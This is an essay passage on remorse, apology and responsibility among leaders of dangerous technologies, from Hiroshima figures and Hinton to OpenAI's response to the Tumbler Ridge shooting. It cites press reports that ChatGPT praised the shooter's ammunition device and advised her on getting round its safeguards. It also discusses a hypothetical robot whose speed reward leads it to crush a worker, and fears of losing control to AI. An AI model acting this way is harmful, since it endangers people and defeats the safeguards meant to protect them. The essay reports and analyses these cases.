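Claude Eatherly, who had far less power than McNamara, became a symbol of far greater remorse. He piloted the weather plane that flew over Hiroshima about an hour before the attack and reported that the sky was clear enough to bomb. After the war he forged cheques, took part in robberies and spent long periods in a psychiatric hospital. Newspapers attributed his behaviour to guilt over Hiroshima.

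In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders began writing to Eatherly from Vienna. Their letters appeared in English as *Burning Conscience* (1961). Anders told Eatherly that his distress was a sign of moral health. Eatherly had played a small part in a huge operation he did not control, yet he refused to treat this as an excuse. Anders was praising something close to what this debate calls agent-regret.

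Eatherly seemed to be an exception to a thesis that Anders had set out in *The Obsolescence of Man* (German 1956). Anders argued that people can now produce far more than they can imagine or feel. We can mourn one person, and perhaps picture ten dead, but a bomber crew can kill 100,000 people as easily as ten. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. If he is right, leaders seem to have an excuse for feeling nothing:

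1. Technology lets one person help to kill more people than anyone can imagine or mourn.
2. So nobody can feel remorse in proportion to such a harm.
3. Nobody is to blame for failing to feel what nobody can feel.
4. So a leader who feels no remorse for such a harm is not to blame for its absence.

The first three steps are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. They excuse a leader for feeling too little, but they don't excuse feeling nothing, because someone who cannot mourn 100,000 people can still mourn one of them. Truman, for example, could not have pictured everyone who would die in another attack, but he could still think about the children.

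The scale of the harm also cannot fully explain a lack of remorse. Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, said for the rest of his life that he had no regrets and slept well. He had the same human limits as Eatherly and contributed more to the deaths. Tibbets believed that the bomb had saved lives by ending the war, so his calm may have come from a moral judgement rather than a failure of imagination. Anyone who calls his calm a failing must therefore address whether he was right.

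Anders thought that people have a duty to stretch their imagination until it catches up with what they make, and he did not offer the gap between the two as an excuse. Jonas similarly thought we must learn to fear for distant generations. On this view, a leader is not at fault for being unable to feel 100,000 deaths, but she is at fault if she avoids the photographs, never meets a survivor and asks only for totals. She still needs the totals, because 100,000 deaths may upset her no more than 1,000 would, so she should not rely on her feelings to measure the harm.

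Writers still dispute whether Eatherly felt the remorse that made him famous. In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie argued that the story was largely a myth. Some reports implied that Eatherly had dropped the bomb, which he had not, and Huie thought he began using guilt to explain his crimes after it brought him attention. Ronnie Dugger's biography *Dark Star* (1967) was more sympathetic and took his distress seriously. Eatherly may have been both troubled and glad of the attention. The thesis about the gap does not depend on him, but his case is weak evidence that an ordinary conscience can overcome it.

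### Hinton and the Oppenheimer comparison

For several years newspapers have looked for an Oppenheimer of AI, and they have usually chosen Geoffrey Hinton. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work. But in the original *New York Times* interview, as quoted in The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, only "a part of him" had this regret, and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. When people asked him why he worked on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet work, but by then he had stopped.

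In December 2024, in Stockholm to collect a Nobel Prize, Geoffrey Hinton narrowed his regret further. He said he had no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as saying that in the same circumstances he "would do the same again". He did wish he had thought about safety earlier, and in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* he explains that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off. A year later, he again distinguished guilt from hindsight in an interview with Zhao (2025).

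By January 2026 Geoffrey Hinton sounded more unhappy. He told the BBC it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", according to Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*. But Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that he would not undo his work and still gave the excuse that AI would have arrived without him, saying he might have sped it up "by a week or so".

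Hinton's definition of guilty regret leaves out negligent ignorance. He points out that the computer scientist Alan Turing had hinted at the danger in the early 1950s. In the 1980s, when neural networks could do very little, Hinton's ignorance was easy to excuse. It became harder to excuse as the networks improved, but he does not distinguish the two periods when he talks of hindsight.

His estimate of a week is also hard to reconcile with his history. In the Nobel interview, he recalls that almost everyone in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that he needed the confidence to keep going when others said he was wrong. Researchers are hardest to replace when hardly anyone else wants to do the work. He may be right about recent years, when thousands of people have worked on the same problems.

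Hinton now acts as if the future is less fixed than he once thought. In 2023, MIT Sloan reported, he called the development of AI "inevitable" given competition between companies and countries. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for American senators (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), and in October he joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he told Kennedy (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*) that he wanted AI slowed down and doubted that fear of China was a good reason to press on. These appeals make sense only if people can still change the outcome. That does not prove he could have changed it in the 1980s, but a researcher who used his excuse today would be ignoring his advice.

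Like Oppenheimer, Hinton is a scientist who warned about the use of his own work. Chief executives of AI companies resemble Oppenheimer less, but *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports the physicist Max Tegmark's view that many of them now face an "Oppenheimer moment". Tegmark was thinking of a scene in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which soldiers take the bomb away and the scientists realise that they are losing control of it. Those scientists lost control to a government, but Tegmark's deeper fear is that people will lose control to the AI itself, which, unlike a bomb, could choose its own targets.

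Oppenheimer also worked for a government at war, and Truman decided to use the bomb. An AI executive both directs the building of the technology and decides when to release it, so she cannot say that someone else is responsible for any harm it causes. She also has more chances to stop than Oppenheimer had. She may also become very rich, and in Shaked's article, the AI researcher Yossi Keshet speculates that people who earn that kind of money "don't regret what they do".

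The largest difference between Oppenheimer and AI leaders is timing. Oppenheimer spoke about sin in 1947, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, while the catastrophe that AI leaders warn about has not happened. Their position is closer to that of Franck and Rotblat in 1944 and 1945.

| Person | Role | Stated feeling | Action | Known effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Directed the laboratory that designed the bomb | Said physicists had "known sin", but did not regret the technical success | Advised using the bomb, then worked for international control and opposed a crash hydrogen bomb programme | His plan for international control failed, and Truman overruled him on the hydrogen bomb |
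| Truman | President who approved the bombings | No public regret, but private horror at killing more people | Ordered a halt to atomic attacks after Nagasaki | No further atomic attacks |
| Szilard and Franck | Scientists at the Chicago laboratory | Mainly fear of an arms race | Report and petition before Hiroshima | None on the bombing |
| Rotblat | Physicist at Los Alamos | Unease once Germany had no bomb programme | Left in 1944, later co-founded Pugwash | None on the bombing, and probably some on the 1963 test ban |
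| McNamara | Secretary of defence | "Wrong, terribly wrong", 27 years after leaving office | Advised limiting the war in private, commissioned a secret history | Johnson rejected the advice, but the leaked history informed the public |
| Eatherly | Pilot of the Hiroshima weather plane | Guilt, though its sincerity is disputed | Letters with Anders, published in 1961 | None known |
| Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks | Sadness and hindsight regret, but no guilt | Left Google, campaigns to slow AI down | Too early to tell |

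## Taking responsibility and apologising

Oppenheimer, McNamara and Hinton spoke mainly for themselves, but the head of an AI company who apologises usually speaks for thousands of people, and sometimes about machine behaviour that none of them chose. It can then be hard to tell whether anyone was at fault and what the leader is admitting.

### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine injures someone, we look for a person who designed, owned or operated it badly. Andreas Matthias thought this search can fail for machines that learn, which leaves a responsibility gap. His reasoning has four steps:

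1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could control and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers of a learning machine often can't, because much of what it does comes from its training and experience rather than from their instructions.
3. Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that such machines do.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a dilemma that Matthias saw in learning machines. We can use them and accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do, or give them up and lose their convenience.

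Suppose a company trains warehouse robots by rewarding them for fast deliveries. One robot learns that the quickest route crosses the staff walkway, and it crushes a packer. Nobody programmed or expected that route, but the engineers knew that heavy machines were learning to move fast near people. They don't need to have predicted the route to be at fault. They were reckless if they saw the danger and ran the risk without a good enough reason, and negligent if they never thought about it.

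*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) makes a similar point about a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway and injures a cyclist. Like Hart's drunken captain, she is responsible for the injury despite losing control, because she chose to take the risk.

That conclusion needs amending, because knowingly taking a risk is not always wrong. A driver whose doctor has cleared her after ten years without a seizure may have done nothing to deserve blame. The chapter also discusses mainly whether users are to blame, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, who has probably bought an approved product and knows little about how it works. The argument is stronger against the makers, who know more about the product and can do more to change it.

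Some gap in responsibility remains, since there may be nobody to blame for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. AI companies can seldom claim that a harm was unforeseeable, because they describe the dangers of their products in print.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Even if nobody was at fault, the packer's family would expect the company to do more than tell them so. The philosopher David Enoch offers an explanation in "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012), where he distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. The lorry driver in the case Williams used to introduce agent-regret is not to blame for the child's death. But he can take responsibility for it, by an act of will a little like making a promise, and so become answerable to the parents. Enoch thinks that people sometimes have a duty to do this. If the driver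 refuses, we can blame him for refusing, since that was his choice, without blaming him for an accident he did not control.

A person cannot take responsibility for just anything. If a stranger in another country apologised for the accident, the parents would be baffled. Enoch compares the limits of a person's agency to a penumbra, the half-lit edge of a shadow. The penumbra includes things we did not choose but that are still connected with us, such as the accidental results of our actions or what our children do.

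In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) applies a similar idea to computing. He imagines a child who angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had missed something about being a parent. Goetze calls the connection between parent and child moral entanglement, because it is unclear where the parents' agency ends and the child's begins.

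Goetze argues that engineers are entangled with an AI system in the same way, because they choose its training data and goals and judge when it is ready. If it harms someone, they owe the victims an apology, an explanation and, where possible, compensation. They should also repair the system, or in some cases stop making it. In return, they can take some credit when it does good. Goetze worries that while responsibility stays unclear, people in computing can accept praise for their inventions and deflect demands to put things right.

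He does not think law can close the gap. A strict-liability rule would make somebody pay, but we would still not know how to regard that person. He also does not think it helps to "punish" a system by retraining it, which he compares to retraining a dangerous dog.

Goetze assigns the duty mainly to people with technical expertise, though he suggests that a senior leader who insists on using an untested system despite the experts' warnings may be a better candidate. The case for assigning it to leaders is usually at least as strong as the case for assigning it to engineers, because leaders decide what the engineers build and how long they may test it. His account also implies, awkwardly, that a founder who has devoted her life to a company would owe its victims more than a hired manager who made the same decisions but thinks of them as a job, because the duty grows with the importance of the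 connection to a person's identity. What a leader controlled and gained seems a better measure of the duty.

Leaders can also "take responsibility" as a way to avoid admitting fault. Suppose the engineers had warned the chief executive about the walkway and she had ignored them. If she then takes responsibility for a tragedy that she says nobody could have prevented, she sounds generous while implying that she did nothing wrong. She owes the packer's family an admission of fault.

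### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He begins with tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and every option leaves a moral remainder. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients faces such a choice. People may cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, handing the decision to somebody else, or deciding for themselves and living with it.

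Handing the decision to another person often just moves the distress to them. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher argues that delegating to machines can be a less distressing way to cope, provided we accept that nobody may be responsible for the result. He also fears that, eager to find a culprit, we may unfairly punish people for how they resolved a dilemma that had no clean solution.

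Deciding whether to report a chatbot's user to the police can be a tragic choice. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for violent conversations, and two of the users will later attack someone (these figures are invented). If the company reports all 1,000, the police will investigate 998 people who would have hurt nobody, including some frightened teenagers who may never confide in anyone again. If it reports only the 50 most alarming, it may miss both attackers. The people who make these decisions can suffer for them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who says his staff know they may make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

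A machine could apply the threshold for reporting users and spare staff the individual decisions, but someone would still have to set it. A leader who chooses to report 50 users rather than 1,000 has made the tragic choice for all of them in advance and remains responsible for the rule. Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and his argument is most convincing for an exhausted doctor on a night shift. Executives have more time to think and a financial reason to prefer a system in which nobody is to blame.

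*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that even a real responsibility gap need not be a moral disaster. Engineers can often stop a system from repeating a mistake without blaming anyone, and a funeral can affirm a victim's worth without naming a culprit. But a family may also want somebody to acknowledge that their relative should not have died that way, and only a person or organisation with some connection to the death can do this.

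### What a full apology needs

Accounts of apology differ in how much they demand. The philosopher Nick Smith sets out about a dozen conditions in his book *I Was Wrong* (2008). A shorter list is enough for judging leaders:

- She names the wrong. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told bereaved parents at an American Senate hearing in January 2024 that he was sorry for everything they had been through, he expressed sympathy without naming anything Meta had done.
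- She admits her own part in it, which "mistakes were made" leaves out.
- She feels remorse.
- She offers whatever repair is possible.
- She changes the practice that led to the wrong.

Victims can tell at once whether an apology names the wrong and admits the speaker's part in it, but they may need months to find out whether the repair and reform are real. Nobody can observe remorse directly, so victims have to infer it largely from everything else the speaker does.

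These conditions assume that the speaker did something wrong. A lorry driver who killed a child through no fault of his own can still tell the parents he is sorry he did it, and offer help, but a confession of fault would be false.

### Can a company feel remorse?

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have an equivalent of guilt. They start from the view that some companies have their own beliefs and aims, which shape decisions even as employees come and go. In the same way, a company might treat something it did as wrong, give up normal business to deal with it, try to make amends, and become reluctant to do it again. They think such a state can do what guilt does in a moral agent, even if the company has no inner experience.

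In *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017), Amy Sepinwall argues that a proper target of blame must be capable of emotion, and that companies are not. Blame is partly an attempt to make a wrongdoer feel the weight of what he did, and on her view only the individual members of a company could feel that.

The two sides may disagree more about what counts as remorse than about how companies behave. If feeling pain is part of understanding a death one has caused, a company's equivalent of guilt is incomplete. But it can include a new reporting rule, with a budget and a named person in charge, that may last for decades, whereas the company loses a grieving chief executive's remorse when she retires. Victims therefore have reason to want both personal remorse and lasting changes to how the company works.

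A chief executive who apologises on behalf of a company acknowledges what it did and commits it to repair and reform. She can do this sincerely even if she joined after the events. She may also be apologising for her own part, and then her own feelings matter. "We" suits the company's apology, but she should say "I" when apologising for a decision she made herself.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting.

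On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) counts eight victims, six of them children.

Altman promised the province's premier, David Eby, and the town's mayor that he would apologise. The Peak's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* reports that he also said he had changed ChatGPT's reporting process. His letter of apology is dated 23 April, and the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published it in full the next day.

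| Condition | What Altman wrote | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong | "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" | Whether OpenAI should have alerted them, and how ChatGPT answered the shooter |
| Admitting one's part | "We" did not alert the police | Who decided, why, and whether he was involved |
| Remorse | He was "deeply sorry" and had often thought of the community | Any statement that he or OpenAI had done wrong |
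| Repair | "Words can never be enough" | Any offer of help or compensation |
| Changed practice | A renewed commitment to "find ways to prevent tragedies like this" | Any particular change |

Altman did better than Zuckerberg on the first condition, because he identified something his company had failed to do. But a person can be sorry that he did not call the police while thinking that his decision was reasonable at the time, so the letter is as consistent with regret as with remorse.

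Eby called the apology necessary but grossly insufficient. Cia Edmonds, whose daughter Maya Gebala was 12 when she suffered catastrophic injuries at the school, called it "empty, soulless" and asked whether Altman had used ChatGPT to draft it, according to CFJC Today. "We do not accept it," she wrote. Altman had given her little evidence of remorse besides his word. Her reaction does not prove that he felt none, since victims may turn down a sincere apology and do not owe anyone forgiveness.

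Fear of lawsuits may explain some of his caution, but the families still did not get an admission of fault. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 prevents people from using an apology to prove fault in the province's courts, even if it includes an admission. But most of the victims' cases are now in California, where the comparable rule protects expressions of sympathy but not statements of fault. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to strike out "we were wrong".

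An apology also requires repair and reform after the letter. In late April, OpenAI said that it had already strengthened its safeguards and that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (Michigan Public, 2026). The shooting took place eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so a strict reading of "imminent" might not have covered the conversations of June 2025. A convincing promise of reform would make clear whether OpenAI would report the same account today, and Altman's letter does not.

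Efforts to repair the harm have gone badly. In September Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then sued the company and Altman for the costs of emergency response and recovery. The province is demolishing the school and has to pay for a new one. It alleges that Altman promised reforms and the company never followed through, and it wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI responds to threats of violence (Thubron, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, TechSpot, 2026). Kwon says the company has approached the litigation with respect for the victims and will continue to engage in good faith.

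### What the lawsuits allege

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, followed in September. According to Bond, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. In the September complaints, they also allege that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled this recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision. They make the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", which means that they believe it but do not know it at first hand. British Columbia makes a similar allegation about Altman and other senior executives, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*.

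OpenAI disputes this account. Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and says the investigators report to Kwon himself. He also denies that political or public relations concerns played any part. The remarks that Bond quotes do not address whether Altman was involved.

No court has decided who is right. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, except for narrow redactions and the exchanges about weapons and explosives. Her ruling concerns public access to documents and does not find OpenAI or Altman liable.

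What Altman owes depends on which version of events is true. If he approved the decision against his staff's advice, he should have written "I" instead of "we", and he owes the families a personal admission. If he first heard of the account after the shooting, "we" was accurate, and he is responsible for the process his staff used to decide. Nobody has established that a call to the police would have prevented the attack, though the province claims it would have. Failing to call could still have been wrong, just as ignoring a safety warning is wrong even when acting on it would have changed nothing.

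People made the decision not to call, so it leaves little room for a responsibility gap. ChatGPT's replies are a better candidate for one. Corley described them as a central issue in the cases, because the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The Canadian Press also describes reports in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on getting round its safeguards. These are journalists' reports, not court findings, and at least one relies on unnamed sources.

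Altman did not mention those replies in his apology. Nobody at OpenAI wrote them, but a company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can foresee that some will talk to it about killing. If the reports are accurate, the main question is whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent such replies, which is an ordinary question about negligence.

Goetze counts explaining what happened as part of taking responsibility, and by that standard OpenAI's efforts to keep the logs secret count against it. The company cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. OpenAI's request that the court dismiss the lawsuits is easier to reconcile with an apology, because a company can be sorry and still have a view about which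 court should hear the case. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company argues the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are.

### What executives say about their burden

In September 2025, three months after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Altman who decides how ChatGPT handles moral questions. "The person you should hold accountable is me," Altman said. A year later, after the shooting, he said "You get used to anything" about the pressures of his position.

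The later remark is not necessarily callous. Surgeons get used to operating on people who may die, and this probably makes their patients safer. But a leader who gets used to the danger may lose some of the reluctance that Williams valued. One sentence in an interview cannot show whether this has happened to Altman.

Other chief executives describe a heavier burden. In a joint interview with *The Economist* in January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he worried about catastrophe all the time and did not sleep much because of it. He thought the people leading the technology probably had too much responsibility. Amodei said his decisions felt balanced on a knife edge between building too slowly and building too fast, and he expected to feel at fault if either went badly. In November 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with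 a few companies and people making these decisions.

These statements commit the speakers to different things. Hassabis's remark about sleep commits him only to being truthful about how he sleeps. But if he thinks that a few people have too much responsibility, he should help move some of it elsewhere. Amodei's discomfort gives him the same obligation, and his proposal for a regulator that could block dangerous models is the kind of step it requires.

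Amodei's prediction that he would feel at fault is harder to interpret. If he would blame himself after any bad outcome, the feeling cannot help him choose what to do now, and it would not distinguish a reasonable decision that went wrong from a reckless one. He might be describing agent-regret, which implies no fault. But if the disaster happened because he had ignored a warning, he would owe people more than agent-regret, and they should not let him decide whether he was at fault.

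Altman's statement of September 2025 commits him to the most. It resembles what Enoch calls taking responsibility, except that Altman did it before the harm. Someone who tells the public to hold him accountable should answer its questions about what his company did, and should not let junior staff take the blame for decisions he made or approved. He should also let other people decide what consequences he faces, unlike Weber's politician, who sets his own penalty.

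OpenAI's history shows how difficult it can be to hold leaders accountable. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back in charge within five days, after most of the employees threatened to leave. Whether or not the board's reasons were good, its formal authority over him was not enough to enforce its decision.

Altman's words in 2025 did not waive his legal defences. Although Carlson had asked about ChatGPT's moral rules rather than reports to the police, deciding when to report a violent user is also a moral decision about how ChatGPT works. Altman can still tell the families whether anyone asked him about the account in June 2025 and, if so, what he answered.

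## Does it matter for governance whether executives reflect on what they do?

In March 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that he practises "zero" introspection, or "as little as possible". He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which finances makers of AI and weapons, so he influences which dangerous technologies reach the market.

Versolexis' *Marc Andreessen the world is more malleable than you think*, a transcript of the interview, gives Andreessen's reasons. He had found that people who dwell on the past "get stuck" in it, at work and at home. He thought the demand for guilt and self-criticism was a recent invention and blamed it on Sigmund Freud's Vienna. He also complained about founders who take psychedelic drugs under pressure, come back at peace and leave to teach surfing in Indonesia. When a friend asked how he knew they weren't happier, he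 answered that their companies were failing. He said that many of the best founders have almost no neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, though he granted that some great ones have plenty.

Carnegie Council's *Zero Introspection* (2026) treats these remarks as a rejection of ethical reflection and of moral duties to others. In *Marc Andreessen's Dangerously Unexamined Life*, an article for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) calls zero introspection "a permission slip for zero accountability". He points to the firm's investments in Anduril, which sells targeting software to the American army, and Shield AI, whose drones Israeli forces have used in Gaza. He also argues that we use the same parts of the brain to understand ourselves and other people, so a man who stops examining himself will get worse at imagining other people's lives. This is weak evidence, because two abilities can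 share a brain region without one declining when the other does.

Elon Musk sided with Andreessen in a post that Michaelson quotes in *It Matters that Marc Andreessen is Sometimes Really Dumb*: "Reinforcing negative neural pathways via therapy or introspection is a recipe for misery." Leslie (2026), in *Against Introspection*, partly defends Andreessen. He thinks Andreessen's history is mostly silly, but that the critics overstated their case when they cited people like the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who wanted to improve himself rather than to discover a unique inner self. Leslie also thinks that self-doubt conflicts with the speed at which entrepreneurs have to move. That is a real drawback for a company that sells shoes online, but if a product might kill people, a slower launch may be what the public needs.

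Whether people introspected before Freud has little bearing on how executives should behave now. Even if they did not, they also had not built atomic bombs, so their example is a poor guide for executives who develop high-risk technologies.

### Four different activities

The two sides were often talking about different things. Suppose an executive has released an AI model that criminals use to rob pensioners. She might do any of the following:

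- **Introspection.** She looks at her own thoughts and feelings. She notices that she is anxious, and wonders whether this has something to do with her father.
- **Reflection.** She examines her conduct, her motives and their effects on others. She asks why she approved the release, whether her bonus influenced her, and what happened to the pensioners.
- **Brooding.** She lies awake replaying the meeting and never decides anything.
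- **Remorse.** She recognises with pain that she wronged the pensioners, and wants to repay them.

The executive can reflect without feeling remorse, for example if she finds that she took every reasonable precaution. She can also introspect for years without thinking about the pensioners.

Andreessen's complaint about people who get stuck in the past is mainly about brooding, and Michaelson accuses him of confusing introspection with rumination, guilt and regret. According to TBPN Digest's *David Senra on the Founders podcast, Marc Andreessen going viral* (2026), the podcast's host later distinguished thinking (solving problems) from introspection (ruminating about oneself). Asking whether one's work wrongs other people does not clearly fit either category.

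In 2003 the psychologists Wendy Treynor, Richard Gonzalez and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema published a study in which they questioned more than a thousand Californian adults twice, a year apart. People who brooded tended to be more depressed a year later, while those who reflected, by trying to understand their problems, tended to be less depressed. Musk may therefore be right about brooding, but he should not extend his warning to all self-examination.

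Andreessen does have views about his effect on others. He told Senra that the world's big problem is too little technology, and he has written that people who slow it down have blood on their hands. He showed little interest in second-guessing those views.

### Why the public might care

An investor's inner life would normally be his own business. It becomes a question of governance, meaning how a society controls dangerous activities, only if the following argument works:

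1. Rules leave the leaders of dangerous technology wide discretion.
2. Whether these leaders reflect on their conduct changes how they use that discretion.
3. On the whole, the change is towards safety.
4. No institution can supply the same thing.
5. So it matters for governance whether these leaders reflect.

The first premise is mostly true at present. Amodei could delay a training run by six weeks, and OpenAI's staff could decide whether to tell the police about a violent user. Some leaders also try to shape the rules that will bind them. Common Dreams reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders put $115 million into the 2026 American midterm elections, including $50 million for a network that supports AI-friendly candidates. UnHerd observes that politicians increasingly look to venture capitalists for direction, while the public has to live with the results of the investors' bets.

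Research on large companies suggests that competition leaves chief executives some of the discretion that the law allows, so different people would make different decisions in the same job. A 2003 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved from one large American company to another. It found that patterns of investing, borrowing and cutting costs partly followed the managers to their new companies. This is evidence that top managers differ, but it does not prove that they caused the changes, because a board that wants to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter.

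Competition may have more effect on who becomes a leader. If investors share Andreessen's apparent preference for founders who never second-guess themselves, fewer reflective people will become leaders, however much good they would do.

### Arendt on thoughtlessness

The best-known argument for the second and third premises comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In 1961 she attended part of the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of millions of Jews to their deaths. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a man who talked in clichés, cared about his career and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness" and called what she had seen "the banality of evil".

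Arendt developed the idea in later essays, where she followed Socrates in describing thinking as a silent conversation with oneself. Someone who has this conversation cannot avoid facing what he has done. He will refuse to murder, partly because he does not want to spend his life with a murderer. Someone who never starts the conversation lacks this reason to refuse and will adopt whatever rules the people around him follow, so he can do great wrong without being very wicked.

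Arendt's former husband, Günther Anders, blamed the scale of modern technology for people's failure to imagine what they do, but on Arendt's account a clerk with a pencil could fail in the same way. Futrelle mentions her when he quotes Gary Steele, the chief executive of Shield AI, who said, "We literally spend no time talking about the politics of particular missions." Steele may believe that elected governments should decide where to use drones, but Arendt would presumably still have wanted someone at the company to spend some time considering the politics of those missions.

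Historians have attacked Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. David Cesarani pointed out in 2004 that she had missed much of the trial. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (German 2011, English 2014), Bettina Stangneth used recordings and notes from Argentina, where Eichmann talked at length with fellow Nazis in 1957. He was proud of his work, and said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews in their statistics. This evidence suggests that Eichmann, on trial for his life, was partly acting when he came across as a dull bureaucrat in court. Christopher Browning concluded that Arendt's idea was important but that Eichmann was the wrong example of it.

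The new evidence also weakens Arendt's thesis. Eichmann had a worldview and had thought about how to defend it. Martin Heidegger, Arendt's teacher, was a professional philosopher, and he joined the Nazi party. Her defenders can answer that neither man thought in her sense, because neither seriously considered how things looked to the victims. But if we only call something "thinking" when it leads a person away from terrible acts, her thesis becomes true by definition and predicts nothing. A narrower version is more useful. It recommends thinking that includes the standpoint of the people one might harm, and leaves open how often this changes what anyone does.

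### How decent people switch off their standards

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people with ordinary moral standards do cruel things. In his view, we normally refrain because we expect to condemn ourselves afterwards. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways people prevent that self-condemnation. The phrases in the table are invented, and each could be true.

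| Mechanism | What an AI executive might say | What a fair judge would check |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification: presenting the harm as serving a worthy end | "We are doing this to cure cancer" | How likely the cure is, and whether it requires this risk |
| Euphemistic labelling: giving the harm a mild name | "The agent showed some unexpected behaviour" | What it did, and to whom |
| Advantageous comparison: pointing to something worse | "You should see our competitors" | Whether this product is safe enough by itself |
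| Displacement of responsibility: pointing to an authority | "It is for governments to set the limits" | Whether she has lobbied against those limits |
| Diffusion of responsibility: spreading it over a group | "Safety is everybody's job here" | Who could have stopped the launch |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | "Nobody has proved that our product caused it" | Whether the company has looked |
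| Dehumanisation: ceasing to see victims as people | "These are edge cases" | Whether anyone has spoken to them |
| Attribution of blame: blaming victims or circumstances | "He broke our terms of use" | How easy the misuse was to foresee |

Showing that a defence fits one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement does not refute it. An executive who says that her competitors are worse may be disengaging, or she may have a sound argument that the technology is safer in her hands. We can tell which only by checking the facts.

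Bandura thought that people excuse their harmful conduct most effectively when they combine justifications, euphemisms and comparisons with worse conduct, because together these replace guilt with pride. This complicates the claim that reflection makes leaders safer, since an intelligent leader who examines her conduct may just construct a better justification for it.

He also noticed that people in authority deliberately avoid learning too much. In the Iran-Contra affair, a secret American arms deal of the 1980s, the secretary of state told an adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." Frank Terpil, an arms dealer who supplied the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, said of how his weapons were used, "I don't ever want to know that." The gene-therapy executive did the same when she kept an awkward test off the agenda, and reflection would have helped her only if it had led her to order the test.

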